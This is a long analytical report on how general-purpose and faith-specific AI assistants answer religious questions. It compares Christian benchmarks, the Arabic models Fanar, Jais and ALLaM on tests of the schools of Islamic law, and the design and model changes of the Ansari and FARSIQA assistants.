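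These averages hide large differences between models. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it. For nine of the 14 groups, fewer than three-quarters of the models agreed on whether joining or leaving deserved more support. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the others tended to encourage it. General-purpose assistants have therefore not converged on this question, and the advice people get depends partly on which company's product they use. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that the companies' later training explains much of this, because they doubt that the initial training text alone would produce such different patterns.

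They decline to call the asymmetries bias, since a model may be responding to real differences, such as how hard a religion is to leave. The launch announcement, Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), was worded less carefully and reported "significant biases". An advantage of the method is that no theologian has to write a reference answer. But it treats equal encouragement as the ideal, and not every tradition agrees. Rabbis have traditionally discouraged would-be converts to Judaism, so a model that followed their example would look asymmetric.

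### Grading answers as Christian

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) used Gloo's own benchmark to score 20 models on 807 questions about seven areas of life, from finances to faith. They scored each model once by a general standard of human flourishing and once by a Christian one. AI judges graded the open questions, and for the Christian version they played the role of Christian experts. Gloo's staff wrote the benchmark with contributors from Biblica, a Bible publisher, and the WinShape Foundation, a Christian charity.

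The paper illustrates the difference with a user who struggles to forgive a friend. A typical answer recommends journaling and therapy, and presents forgiveness as good for the person who forgives. The preferred answer also accepts that forgiveness is hard, but grounds it in God's forgiveness, cites Ephesians and suggests prayer and perhaps a pastor. The average score fell from 78 by the general standard to 61 by the Christian one, and from 79 to 48 in the area of faith. Alibaba's Qwen3 came first by the Christian standard with 70, followed by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.1 with 68. Grok 4 and 4.1 had led the general ranking with 85 but dropped to 63. A small Llama model came last with 41.

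Skytland and colleagues attribute the fall to "procedural secularism", a habit of appealing to personal autonomy and therapeutic language while avoiding religious commitments. Their results fit that description. But the users in the test did not say they were Christians, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a model offers a Christian framework to people whose religion it does not know. A Hindu or an atheist might reasonably prefer the lower-scoring answer about forgiveness. Gloo (2025) announced the benchmark as the first to expose how AI misses Christian values. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells developers access to models it calls "values-aligned".

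The benchmark defines Christianity by the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. It deliberately leaves out church government, the end times and the theology of the sacraments, which would include infant baptism. This keeps Gloo from penalising Baptist or Lutheran doctrine, but a model could also present one church's view of baptism as the view of all Christians without losing points.

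The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical churches in the Calvinist tradition, set a narrower standard. Graham (2025), in *AI Christian Benchmark*, reports how seven assistants answered seven common Google searches, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" Seven scholars, all with ties to Protestant institutions, edited the rubrics and graded the answers by hand. DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity each scored 64, Gemini 61, GPT-4o 59, Grok 52, Claude 50 and Llama 40.

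In The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, a score of 65 or more means that an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed. A score of 80 or more requires the emphasis on the gospel found in the Coalition's founding documents and in historic Protestant confessions. An answer that a Catholic or Orthodox theologian considered perfect might therefore score only in the seventies. The scale ranks Christian traditions as well as models, and a developer who trained a model to raise its score from 70 to 85 would be making it more Protestant. The benchmark also omits infant baptism. The Coalition includes both Baptists and Presbyterians, so it has its own reasons to avoid the subject.

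The Coalition objects most to "all sides" answers, which give Christian, Muslim, Jewish and secular views about equal space. It blames the companies' alignment teams, the staff who train models to be helpful and safe, and claims that no other theory explains such different scores. That claim is too strong, because the products also differ in size, training data and use of web search. The Coalition treats repeated opening sentences as a sign of human interference, but a program that favours likely continuations would often repeat itself anyway. DeepSeek is also an awkward example of a hands-off approach, since by the Coalition's own account people curated 1.5 million examples for training an earlier DeepSeek model. The categories are loose, too. The 2025 report listed three assistants as leading readers away from Christianity and two as giving all sides, while the slides in the G20 Interfaith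 Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) reverse those numbers.

The Coalition asks companies to answer a question about a religion from that religion's point of view, according to the consensus of its adherents, and then offer other perspectives. This would work well for questions about the resurrection, but Christians have no consensus on infant baptism, so a model would have to give the majority view or leave the question out.

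The Coalition also says that any of the assistants can score 100 if the user asks for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition. If so, a church could get most of what CALLM offers by adding one sentence to its prompts. Skytland and colleagues have not tested this and call it an open question. *When AI Is Your Pastor*, a benchmark of pastoral guidance, provides some evidence. It reports that added guidance improved all 14 models tested, but only by about four points on average.

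### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

A company can also ask religious people for advice before it trains its next model. In late March 2026, Anthropic held a two-day meeting at its headquarters with about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, according to Business Report's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Latter-day Saint, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. By May, the company had spoken with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

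Participants in the March meeting told Scientific American (*The pope is warning about AI*) that the aim was to refine Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, and does not want to align it with any one tradition. The company consults religious thinkers mainly about how good character forms. One conversation, with scholars of neuroscience and character, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Anthropic reports markedly less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests, but does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

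This work concerns how Claude behaves more than how it explains anyone's doctrine. It also gives the communities none of the powers of community control. Anthropic chooses the guests and decides what to do with their advice. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended, found the staff sincere but told Scientific American that participants wondered what would happen with the information. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks judging such companies by their actions and business incentives may be more useful than judging their sincerity.

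### One model for everyone

Faith groups can reach more people by persuading a large company to improve its models than by building their own. Israelsen and colleagues put the weekly users of five leading providers at more than 1.5 billion, far more than Magisterium AI claims to reach. Better default behavior in OpenAI's models would also help believers who have never heard of a Christian model. A general-purpose assistant can also describe several churches' positions side by side. Developers of a tool for one church have little reason to include that.

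But the groups want different default answers. When the parents ask about baptism without naming a church, Gloo's test favours an answer with Christian grounding, and The Gospel Coalition wants the consensus view. Anthropic's principle of equal depth points towards the "all sides" answer that the Coalition dislikes. The easiest way for a company to satisfy most of these groups is a short, respectful paragraph too general for any church to object to or to recognise as its own teaching. Influence also depends on resources. The groups that got a hearing had universities, public companies or invitations to San Francisco, while the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom nearly all the models disfavoured, do not appear to have published a benchmark.

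A benchmark could reward disagreement if it had a separate rubric for each church. A model would earn credit for giving Baptists an accurate Baptist answer, giving Lutherans an accurate Lutheran one, and telling everyone else that the churches differ. *When AI Is Your Pastor* moves in this direction by scoring primary and secondary doctrines separately. It reports that comparing perspectives improves answers on secondary doctrines but can make them worse on primary ones. This approach still requires deciding which doctrines are secondary, and churches disagree about that too. Many evangelicals would consider the timing of baptism secondary, but a church that teaches that baptism is necessary for salvation would not.

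## Fanar, Jais and ALLaM: Arabic models tested on the schools of Islamic law

Some tests of Islamic law record a separate correct answer for each school, and researchers have used two of them on Arabic language models supported by Gulf states. The Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha makes Fanar, the Saudi Data and AI Authority makes ALLaM, and Inception, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, makes Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. All three are general assistants for Arabic speakers, but Qatar has also built Fanar-Sadiq for religious questions. The three sponsoring states can pay for training that Longbeard or Gloo could not easily afford, although none of them is itself a school of law.

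### Trained from scratch or built on Gemma and Llama

The institute trained the smaller of the two first-generation Fanar models, Fanar Star, from scratch, and made the larger, Fanar Prime, by continuing the training of Google's Gemma 2. The second generation has a single main model, Fanar-27B, built the same way from Gemma 3. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fanar 2.0* that the institute had only 256 high-end processors, and that Arabic makes up about 0.5% of web text although more than 400 million people speak it. The institute therefore used about 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of carefully selected text, roughly an eighth as much as the first time.

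The same report says that Qatar built Fanar with "no dependency on external AI providers". That is true of how Fanar runs, because the institute runs its own copy of the weights and Google cannot switch it off. But Google chose the text Gemma was first trained on, so Fanar-27B may still have some of Gemma's defaults.

Jais and ALLaM also include both models trained from scratch and models built on Meta's Llama 2. The first Jais models, from 2023, were trained from scratch, later ones were built on Llama 2, and Jais 2 was again trained from scratch. The Saudi authority built several ALLaM models on Llama 2 and trained one with 7 billion parameters from scratch, which is probably the ALLaM-7B in the tests below. A result for one version may therefore not hold for another with the same name.

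### How Fanar-Sadiq answers a question

Fanar-Sadiq sends different types of question to different programs (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026, *Fanar-Sadiq*). A small classifier first decides whether a question concerns Islam. A language model then assigns it to one of nine types, including legal rulings, Quran verses, zakat (obligatory almsgiving), inheritance and prayer times. If the model's confidence is low, another program compares the question with stored examples and picks the closest type. This sorting was right for 90.1% of 705 real queries. Mistakes can be serious, because the answer to an inheritance question sent to the wrong program may rely on improvised arithmetic.

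For a legal ruling, the system searches a collection of scripture, legal manuals and modern fatwas. The paper puts this collection at more than 50,000 documents in one passage and more than 500,000 in another. By default, the system passes up to twelve documents to a Fanar model, with instructions to state the scope of the ruling, separate the ruling from the evidence, cite the source of each point and admit uncertainty when sources conflict.

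The instructions also rank the evidence, with the Quran first, then authentic hadith, then scholarly consensus, then analogy. Most Sunni jurists would accept this order, but the schools differ about what else counts as evidence. Malikis give weight to the practice of the early Muslims of Medina, and Hanafis sometimes set aside an analogy in favor of what they call juristic preference. A model that follows the list strictly could make some Maliki and Hanafi rulings look poorly supported.

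The system takes its Quran quotations from a database. If a user asks for verse 2:255, it copies the Arabic text exactly instead of letting the model recite it from memory. The model can call the same lookup program when it needs a verse's exact words while writing about a legal question. The system also queries the database to answer questions such as how many verses a chapter has. These steps prevent misquotation, and they don't affect the schools' disagreements because the schools share the same scripture.

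Zakat on money is 2.5% of a person's wealth, but only if that wealth reaches a threshold. Fanar-Sadiq sets the threshold at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower. If gold costs $100 a gram and silver $1, the gold threshold is $8,500 and the silver threshold is $595. Someone with $3,000 in savings then owes $75 by the silver standard and nothing by the gold one. Abbas and colleagues chose the lower threshold because some scholars consider it better for the poor. This is a respectable position, but Fanar-Sadiq also applies the lower threshold to users who follow the gold standard.

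According to the paper's abstract, both calculators account for differences between schools, but the published zakat procedure contains no step for them. For example, the procedure adds up all the gold, even though Hanafis require zakat on gold jewellery that a woman wears and the other three schools generally exempt it.

The inheritance calculator does better. It first gives each eligible heir the fixed share the Quran sets, then divides anything left among relatives on the father's side. If the shares add up to more than the whole estate, it reduces them all in proportion. For example, if a man leaves a wife, both parents and two daughters, the wife is due an eighth, each parent a sixth, and the daughters two thirds between them, which adds up to 27/24. The calculator then divides the estate into 27 parts instead of 24, so the wife's share falls from an eighth to a ninth.

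When the schools disagree about a case, the calculator shows the alternatives side by side. If a man dies leaving only his paternal grandfather and a full brother, Abu Hanifa gives everything to the grandfather, while the other three schools give each of them half. Abbas and colleagues list this among the disputes for which the calculator returns parallel results. Users can discover a disagreement without knowing to ask about it, because a programmer wrote the alternatives into the calculator. For ordinary legal questions, users depend on the search program to find the competing views and on the model to report them.

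Fanar-Sadiq averaged 76.5% on five tests of Islamic knowledge, compared with 62.4% for Fanar-27B alone, 77.1% for GPT-5 and 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. It led on open questions meant to expose invented answers, with 65.4% against 56.6% for the best competitor. But the competitors had no search or other tools, so the results don't establish whether Gemini would have done better with the same library. On multiple-choice inheritance questions, Fanar-Sadiq scored 72.2%, compared with 94.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The team suspects that the system sometimes calculates the shares correctly and then picks the wrong option.

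### FiqhQA: answering for a named school

Atif and colleagues built FiqhQA, the earliest of the three tests that cover several schools. They extracted rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, mostly on worship but also on marriage and divorce, and an expert advised them on what to include. They wrote 120 questions in both Arabic and English, with an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, which made 960 question-and-answer pairs. Models had to give the named school's ruling in their own words.

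GPT-4o gave fully correct answers 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic. Fanar scored 37% and 28%, and ALLaM 24% and 9%. All the models did worse in Arabic, the language of the original rulings. The test did not include Jais.

The Fanar model in this test had 9 billion parameters, which matches Fanar Prime, the version built on Gemma 2. Atif and colleagues also tested Google's own 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which got 24% in English and 6% in Arabic, compared with Fanar's 28% in Arabic. This is the closest any of these tests comes to comparing a model before and after a community sponsor retrained it, and the gain in Arabic is large. The comparison doesn't show which part of Qatar's training made the difference, because Google and Qatar also trained their models differently to follow instructions.

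Fanar, the retrained model, was also more even across schools. In English, Gemma answered 28% of the Hanafi questions and 18% of the Maliki ones correctly, while Fanar answered 35% of each correctly. With 120 questions per school, a ten-point gap could be partly chance.

The main objection to FiqhQA is that GPT-4o turned the extracted rulings into questions and answers, graded the models' replies, and came first, which *IslamicMMLU* warns may be circular. Human reviewers checked the questions and answers, and people who graded a sample agreed with GPT-4o reasonably well, so the reference rulings are probably mostly sound. GPT-4o's lead is less certain, because it may have favoured replies worded like the reference answers it had written.

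The reference answers may also favour the Hanafi school, which Atif and colleagues know best. They corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes. In English, GPT-4o scored 56% on Hanafi questions and 37% on Maliki ones, perhaps partly because the Hanafi reference answers were better. But Fanar showed no such gap with the same references, so GPT-4o's training data may well matter too.

Some of the questions came with a stern warning to say "I don't know" when in doubt. In Arabic, Fanar declined to answer 84% of these. In English, it declined only 4% and got 54% wrong. A bilingual user could ask the same question twice and get a wrong answer in English after a refusal in Arabic.

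### IslamicMMLU: what the models know

*IslamicMMLU* is much larger, with 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Quran, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on law. The legal questions come from Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools, which Al-Azhar University in Cairo commissioned. OpenAI's models extracted 2,163 rulings from the encyclopedia and turned them into questions, so this test also depends on generated material. A professor at Al-Azhar reviewed 213 of the legal questions and approved 207.

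The 26 models had to answer with a single letter. Of the legal questions, 800 have no wrong answer and don't count towards the scores, which are percentages here:

| Model | Overall | Quran | Hadith | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8 | 99.3 | 93.0 | 89.1 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 81.6 | 94.4 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
| Fanar | 66.0 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 74.5 |
| Jais-2-70B | 63.4 | 48.1 | 77.8 | 64.4 |
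| ALLaM-7B | 59.5 | 43.2 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Fanar-27B | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.7 | 59.5 |

Ten general-purpose models beat Fanar-Sadiq, and the other Arabic models scored well below it. More Arabic training evidently doesn't offset the leading general models' advantage in size and quality, even though Fanar did much better than Gemma 2 in the earlier test. Going only by these scores, a Muslim who wants accurate rulings would choose Google's model over the ones that Gulf states sponsor.

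Fanar-Sadiq's extra programs help most with the Quran, where it scored 37 points more than plain Fanar, compared with only 3 points more on law. An exact lookup can confirm a verse's wording, but a legal question requires the model to find the right passage and understand it. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't say which Fanar model was inside Fanar-Sadiq or which version it lists as "Fanar".

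Fanar-27B did worse than plain Fanar, although Qatar reports that the 27B model improves on the first generation in other tests of Arabic knowledge. The test format may have hurt Fanar-27B, because models had at most ten tokens for a reply and lost the point if they did not give a valid letter. This penalises any model that starts by explaining its reasoning.

### Which school a model chooses

The 800 unscored questions test which school a model follows by default. Each asks for a ruling without naming a school, and each of the four options is the correct ruling of one Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school's ruling about 200 times.

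Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic models chose the Hanafi one 32–33% of the time. With 26 models tested, some are likely to look biased by chance, so *IslamicMMLU* applies a stricter threshold for statistical significance to each. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a preference that met it.

These figures are inconsistent. A share of 35.6% means that GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali option about 285 times out of 800. On the chi-squared statistic, which the paper uses to measure departures from an even split, GPT-5.1 would then score at least 48, and a model with 32% Hanafi answers would score at least 21. The stricter standard requires only about 15, yet the paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 met it, with 16.06. The percentages may be based on fewer than 800 answers, or one of the calculations may be wrong. It is therefore unclear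 whether the preferences of GPT-5.1 and the Arabic models are more than chance.

The answer options also make the models' choices hard to interpret. One question asks about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option says that the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. The other three say that it is invalid, in slightly different words. A model that consistently treats the marriage as invalid still has to choose among three schools by their wording, while one that treats it as valid always counts as Hanafi. If many questions have one Hanafi ruling and three similar rulings from the other schools, a model that chose at random between "valid" and "invalid" would appear to prefer the Hanafi school.

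### Does Gulf training data explain the Hanafi answers?

*IslamicMMLU* suggests that the Arabic models may lean towards the Hanafi school because of training data from the Gulf, "where Hanafi jurisprudence predominates". But the Hanafi school does not predominate there. Saudi courts have traditionally followed the Hanbali school, which is also the main one in Qatar. The Maliki school is prominent in Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Dubai and among Bahrain's Sunnis, while Oman has many Ibadis, who are neither Sunni nor Shi'i. The Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia. Many migrants in the Gulf come from Hanafi communities in South Asia, but they mostly write in Urdu, Bengali or English. If local writing had shaped Fanar and ALLaM, they would most likely lean towards the Hanbali school.

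Atif and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o's Hanafi results in English are strong because the web seems to have more material from the Hanafi school than from any other. They mention IslamQA.org, which presents rulings by school. The same explanation could apply to the Arabic models, especially those that began as Gemma or Llama. But more Hanafi text should also make a model better at Hanafi law, and Fanar-Sadiq did worse on the Hanafi questions in *IslamicMMLU* (72% correct) than on those for the other schools (79–82%). Plain Fanar had the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro did better on the Hanafi questions than on any other school's, so the questions were not simply harder.

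Older state law may also help explain the result. The Ottoman Empire made the Hanafi school official, and family law in Egypt, Syria and Jordan still draws on it. Arabic legal writing from these countries could therefore favour Hanafi rulings on marriage and divorce, and a fifth of the legal questions concern family law. Researchers could check this by comparing the models' choices on family law with those on prayer. They could also test whether the question format produced the result by counting how often the Hanafi option stands alone.

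### What an even spread proves

The test's ideal is a model that chooses each school's ruling 25% of the time. If a Maliki user asked such a model all 800 questions without naming a school, it would choose the Maliki ruling 200 times and another school's ruling 600 times. Some of those 600 rulings would match the Maliki ruling in practice, as in the marriage question, but many would not. If GPT-5.1 divided its remaining answers evenly, it would choose the Maliki ruling about 172 times, so removing its bias would give this user only about 28 more Maliki rulings.

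Balancing the schools across many questions can lead to a practice that no school accepts. Shafi'is hold that touching a member of the opposite sex breaks wudu but that bleeding from a wound does not. Hanafis hold the reverse. A man who has touched his wife and cut his hand might ask about each separately, get the Hanafi ruling on touch and the Shafi'i ruling on bleeding, and conclude that he can pray. Both schools would tell him to wash again. Jurists call such a combination *talfiq*, and many restrict it. A model that picked a school at random for each question would regularly produce these combinations and still score as unbiased on the test.

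A model could also score well on balance without knowing much, since choosing answers at random would spread them evenly. In *IslamicMMLU*, though, the more accurate models tended to be more balanced, and the paper suggests that better reasoning may reduce bias by itself. The correlation is moderate, and Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception. It was one of the more accurate models but the only one with a significant preference by the paper's standard.

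A good answer to most of the 800 questions would say that the schools differ or ask which school the user follows, but a model that has to reply with one letter can do neither. *IslamicLegalBench* cites Malaysian scholars who recommend that an AI tool either state which school it follows or present several views. A test could reward either approach, for example by letting models write freely and checking whether a Maliki reader could find the Maliki ruling in the reply.

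Users can name their school themselves, but models sometimes give another school's ruling anyway, which was a common mistake in *IslamicMMLU*. Users also won't think to name their school unless they know that the schools disagree on the point.

FiqhQA and *IslamicMMLU* mostly test differences between schools. Al-Jaziri's encyclopedia has limited coverage of minority opinions within a school, as *IslamicMMLU* acknowledges, so a model that could describe the minority Shafi'i opinion on touch and wudu would get little credit for it. The test also excludes Shi'i law.

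### IslamicLegalBench: seven schools and single sources

*IslamicLegalBench* covers more traditions. An expert in Islamic law read 38 legal texts from seven schools: the four Sunni schools, the Twelver and Zaydi Shi'i schools, and the Zahiri school, which follows the apparent meaning of scripture and now has few followers. The resulting 718 test items range from naming a book's author to explaining the reason for a ruling. Coverage is uneven, with about a quarter of the texts from the Hanafi school and only two from the Zahiri.

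The test covers nine general-purpose models but not Fanar, Jais or ALLaM. GPT-5 did best, with about 68% correct. Adding worked examples to the prompt barely helped most models, and the paper concludes that the models lack the necessary knowledge and need more Islamic legal texts in training. Fanar's advantage over Gemma 2 in FiqhQA supports that conclusion, though the results of *IslamicMMLU* suggest that a small collection of good texts may not be enough.

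Some items test whether a model detects a false statement about a school. One describes *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a famous Hanafi work, as a major Maliki one and asks how it illustrates Maliki methods. A model that accepts the premise will describe Hanafi methods as Maliki or invent something. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86% of such false premises when its prompt included examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 8%. GPT-OSS is free to download, so it may attract communities with little money, but it is risky for a tool that has to distinguish between the schools.

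Only five items require a model to compare views across schools, and the paper's example is a dispute between Abu Hanifa and his student Abu Yusuf, both founding figures of the Hanafi school. Such questions are a useful test of diversity within a tradition, but five are too few to judge how well any model handles it.

*IslamicLegalBench* also warns that relying on a single source of training data could create a "legal monoculture" that erases the diversity of Islamic law. Developers often take fatwas from one website, such as IslamQA or Islamweb, because the questions and answers are already in a convenient form. The paper doesn't compare models trained on one site with models trained on several, so the warning is untested. It is plausible, though, because a site's scholars tend to apply the same methods to thousands of questions.

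The same problem can affect how developers check their work. Abbas and colleagues tested Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator on about 880 cases from Islamweb, a Qatari site, and found that it matched the site's answers in 91% of cases in one run and 85% in another. The multiple-choice inheritance test on which Fanar-Sadiq did poorly also comes from Islamweb's fatwas. If the site gives only one school's division of a disputed estate, a program that correctly shows two may lose points for the second. A developer could then raise the program's score by removing the other schools' divisions.

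## Ansari: a Sunni assistant that has changed its base model

Ansari is an open-source assistant that answers questions about Islam from a Sunni point of view. A team led by M. Waleed Kadous launched it in June 2023. The team writes instructions and search tools for models it rents from large companies, rather than training its own as the makers of Fanar and ALLaM do. It has changed supplier twice.

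Most of the information about Ansari comes from its developers. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages by March 2026. It gives an average of about 290 a day, which must describe a recent period, because the total works out at roughly 140 a day since the launch. Users left 1,914 pieces of feedback, of which 85.5% were positive. The most common complaints were that Ansari got stuck in loops, gave wrong answers or didn't answer the question. It also gave some users the previous year's dates for Ramadan.

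The developers sorted a random sample of 10,000 conversations by purpose and found that questions about how to practise Islam were about as common as questions about what it teaches. People asked whether anaesthesia breaks a fast, or how to motivate a teenager who had stopped praying. Imams and teachers often used Ansari to draft sermons and lessons, so some of its answers reach congregations who may not know that Ansari wrote them.

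### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks whether her mosque may hold a funeral prayer for an uncle who was buried abroad. Ansari's software sends the question to Google's Gemini, along with descriptions of four search tools. These cover the Quran, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law with about 18,000 pages, and an encyclopedia of exegesis (explanations of Quranic verses). Gemini can answer immediately or request a search, in which case the software runs the search and returns passages with details such as the verse number, or a hadith's collection and grade of authenticity.

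Gemini reads the passages and can search again. After finding the schools' positions in the law encyclopedia, for example, it might look up the hadith about Najashi's funeral. It repeats this until it writes an answer with citations. It can use the same tool at most three times in a row and make at most ten searches per question, after which it has to answer from what it has found.

The choice of tool can affect which side of a dispute the user sees. For example, a search of the hadith collections alone would find the hadith about Najashi but not the Hanafi and Maliki reading of it. In a sample of 22,081 conversations, Gemini or an earlier model searched the hadith in 43.8% and the law encyclopedia in 34.1%. Kadous and colleagues don't report how often Ansari answered a legal question without searching the encyclopedia.

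They say the collection limits what Ansari may assert. But this limit is mainly an instruction, since the model decides whether to search, and only about 65% of answers cite a primary source. Many of the others may not have needed a citation, such as replies to greetings. Fanar-Sadiq has a stronger safeguard for scripture because its software, rather than the model, copies the verses from a database.

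The team also relies on outside companies and projects for the searches. The installation guide for an earlier version, Ansari Project's *ansari-backend*, required access to OpenAI and a separate service for searching the Quran and hadith. This saves the team from indexing the classical texts, but it lets another organisation affect which passages the model receives first.

### A system prompt as a doctrinal document

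Kadous and colleagues consider the system prompt both a theological and a technical document. They argue that anyone who builds a religious assistant has to decide in writing whose interpretation to favour and how to treat disagreement. Their prompt is public, and they summarise its main rules.

Ansari's prompt makes it an assistant in the Sunni tradition, which should keep its answers consistent where Sunnis and Shi'is differ. General-purpose models don't always manage this. *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 88 questions about such differences and found large inconsistencies between English and Hindi. But Ansari's users may not see Shi'i practice. Sunnis wash their feet in wudu, for example, while Twelver Shi'is wipe them, so someone who asks Ansari how Muslims perform wudu might learn only about washing. That's reasonable if the user knows that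 the tool is Sunni, but on its public code page the Ansari Project says only that it helps Muslims practise and non-Muslims understand Islam.

Another rule requires the model to put scholarly consensus first, so a new Muslim learns that the five daily prayers are obligatory before reading about smaller disagreements over how to perform them. But jurists have disagreed about what counts as consensus. Zahiris accepted only the consensus of the Prophet's Companions, while Malik gave special weight to the scholars of Medina. An answer that begins "scholars agree" hides this dispute unless it specifies which scholars.

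When people agree that a text is authentic, its meaning can also seem settled. A reader commenting on *Faith and Algorithms* (2025), a friendly MuslimMatters article about Ansari, described asking the tool about a hadith in which Adam is sixty cubits tall. According to the reader, Ansari replied that the hadith was completely authentic, that Muslims could not reject it, and that gravity might once have been different. Another reader proposed that the height described Adam in paradise, before he came to earth. This is one person's account of one conversation, but Ansari could have accepted the hadith as authentic and still offered more than one interpretation.

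The prompt also forbids presenting minority opinions as mainstream. This helps users tell unusual views from standard ones, but a minority opinion can matter a great deal in practice. The four Sunni schools traditionally hold that a husband who pronounces three divorces at once has divorced his wife irrevocably. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali scholar who died in 1328, counted them as a single divorce, and Egypt adopted that rule by law in 1929. An Egyptian woman given only the schools' traditional answer would be misinformed about her legal position.

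Whether an opinion is a minority view also depends on which schools are counted. The minority Shafi'i view on touch and wudu, for example, is the preferred view in two other schools. The rule allows Ansari to mention minority opinions, so its effect depends on whether the model leaves them out or only avoids calling them mainstream.

Finally, the model must not declare one legitimate position definitively correct. If it follows this rule, the user who asked about her uncle will see both sides of the dispute, but she will still have to decide what to do. Someone must also decide which positions are legitimate. A list of rulings without guidance makes it easy to pick the most convenient one, and MuslimMatters warns its readers against using AI to look for loopholes. Ansari could often help by asking which school the user follows, but the developers don't list this among their rules.

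Their report mentions no council of scholars that approves the prompt. The main safeguard is that anyone can read the prompt and object. The team released an earlier version of the software under the permissive MIT licence, so a Hanafi seminary could copy it, write its own rules and run a separate assistant. The Ansari Project once planned a platform that Islamic organisations could customise, and MuslimMatters mentions a Malaysian adaptation called Tanyalah Ustaz. Copies like these could do more for diversity within Sunni Islam than a single prompt meant to be fair to everyone.

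### FARSIQA and its Shi'i sources

A tool's religious tradition can also come from the documents it draws on. In *FARSIQA*, Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) present a Persian assistant for "Islamic" questions and say that they sought diverse Islamic perspectives. But most of the sources they list are Shi'i, including WikiShia, ImamatPedia and the websites of the ayatollahs Makarem Shirazi, Khoei and Bahjat. Of the 735,000 documents, 1,000 came from islamqa.com, the most recognisably Sunni source.

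FARSIQA splits a hard question into up to four smaller ones, searches for evidence on each, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. It answered 74.3% of complex questions correctly and rejected 97% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. The refusal test had only 100 questions, such as what the Japanese flag means, so it is weak evidence of how FARSIQA handles religious disputes.

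Shi'i jurists also disagree with one another, and Twelver Shi'is who aren't jurists usually follow the rulings of one senior jurist. If FARSIQA combines passages from several ayatollahs' websites, its answer may not match any one ayatollah's rulings. Its source list has no site named after Ali al-Sistani, one of the most widely followed jurists.

### From GPT to Claude to Gemini

The first version of Ansari used OpenAI's GPT models with a prompt and no search. The developers added search in late 2024, then rebuilt the system around a model that could call the search tools itself, choosing Anthropic's Claude. Kadous and colleagues say that every change of model was based on evidence, but they give no specific evidence for the switch to Claude.

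They explain the move from Claude to Gemini 3.1 Pro by citing *IslamicLegalBench*, which tested Ansari and found the Claude version good at looking things up but weaker at difficult reasoning. The Claude version also accepted 9.8% of the false premises in the test. The Gemini version accepted 3.9% and challenged the other 96.1%, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5.

These percentages come from only 51 questions. The Gemini version challenged 49 of them, the Claude version 46 and GPT-5 42. Ansari's lead over GPT-5 is fairly large, but the three-question difference between its two versions could easily be chance. Across the whole test, the change of model reduced correct answers from 66.9% to 64.5%. The developers may have been right to switch, since they cared most about reasoning and false premises, but the published scores only weakly support that choice.

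The same test casts doubt on how well searching prevents invented answers. Ansari's rate of fabricated or unsupported content was 21.4%, about the same as GPT-5's 21.3% and slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19.2%, although those models had no search tools. Ansari did worst on questions of medium difficulty, with 43.6% correct. Kadous and colleagues say these questions require nuanced reasoning more than retrieval, but according to *IslamicLegalBench* they mostly require exact knowledge, such as the full list of conditions for a contract. A search tool should help with that if it can search the right book, but the test draws on 38 legal texts, and Ansari's main legal source is one encyclopedia.

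The developers emphasise a different result. During Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions, found no fabrications, and gave an average score of 4.41 out of 5. Ordinary questions about fasting are probably much easier to answer from Ansari's library than questions about a particular medieval manual. The sample is also small. An assistant that invented something in one answer out of twelve would still have about a 5% chance of giving 34 answers without a fabrication. The developers don't present the result as a guarantee.

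Ansari's developers later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they found faster, cheaper and better at combining passages into a coherent answer. A typical conversation uses about 100,000 tokens because the model reads so much retrieved text. Such a conversation cost about $0.20 with Claude and now costs about $0.10. At 290 conversations a day, the project would spend around $10,600 a year on the model, which a small charity could raise.

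### Ansari and Gemini on IslamicMMLU

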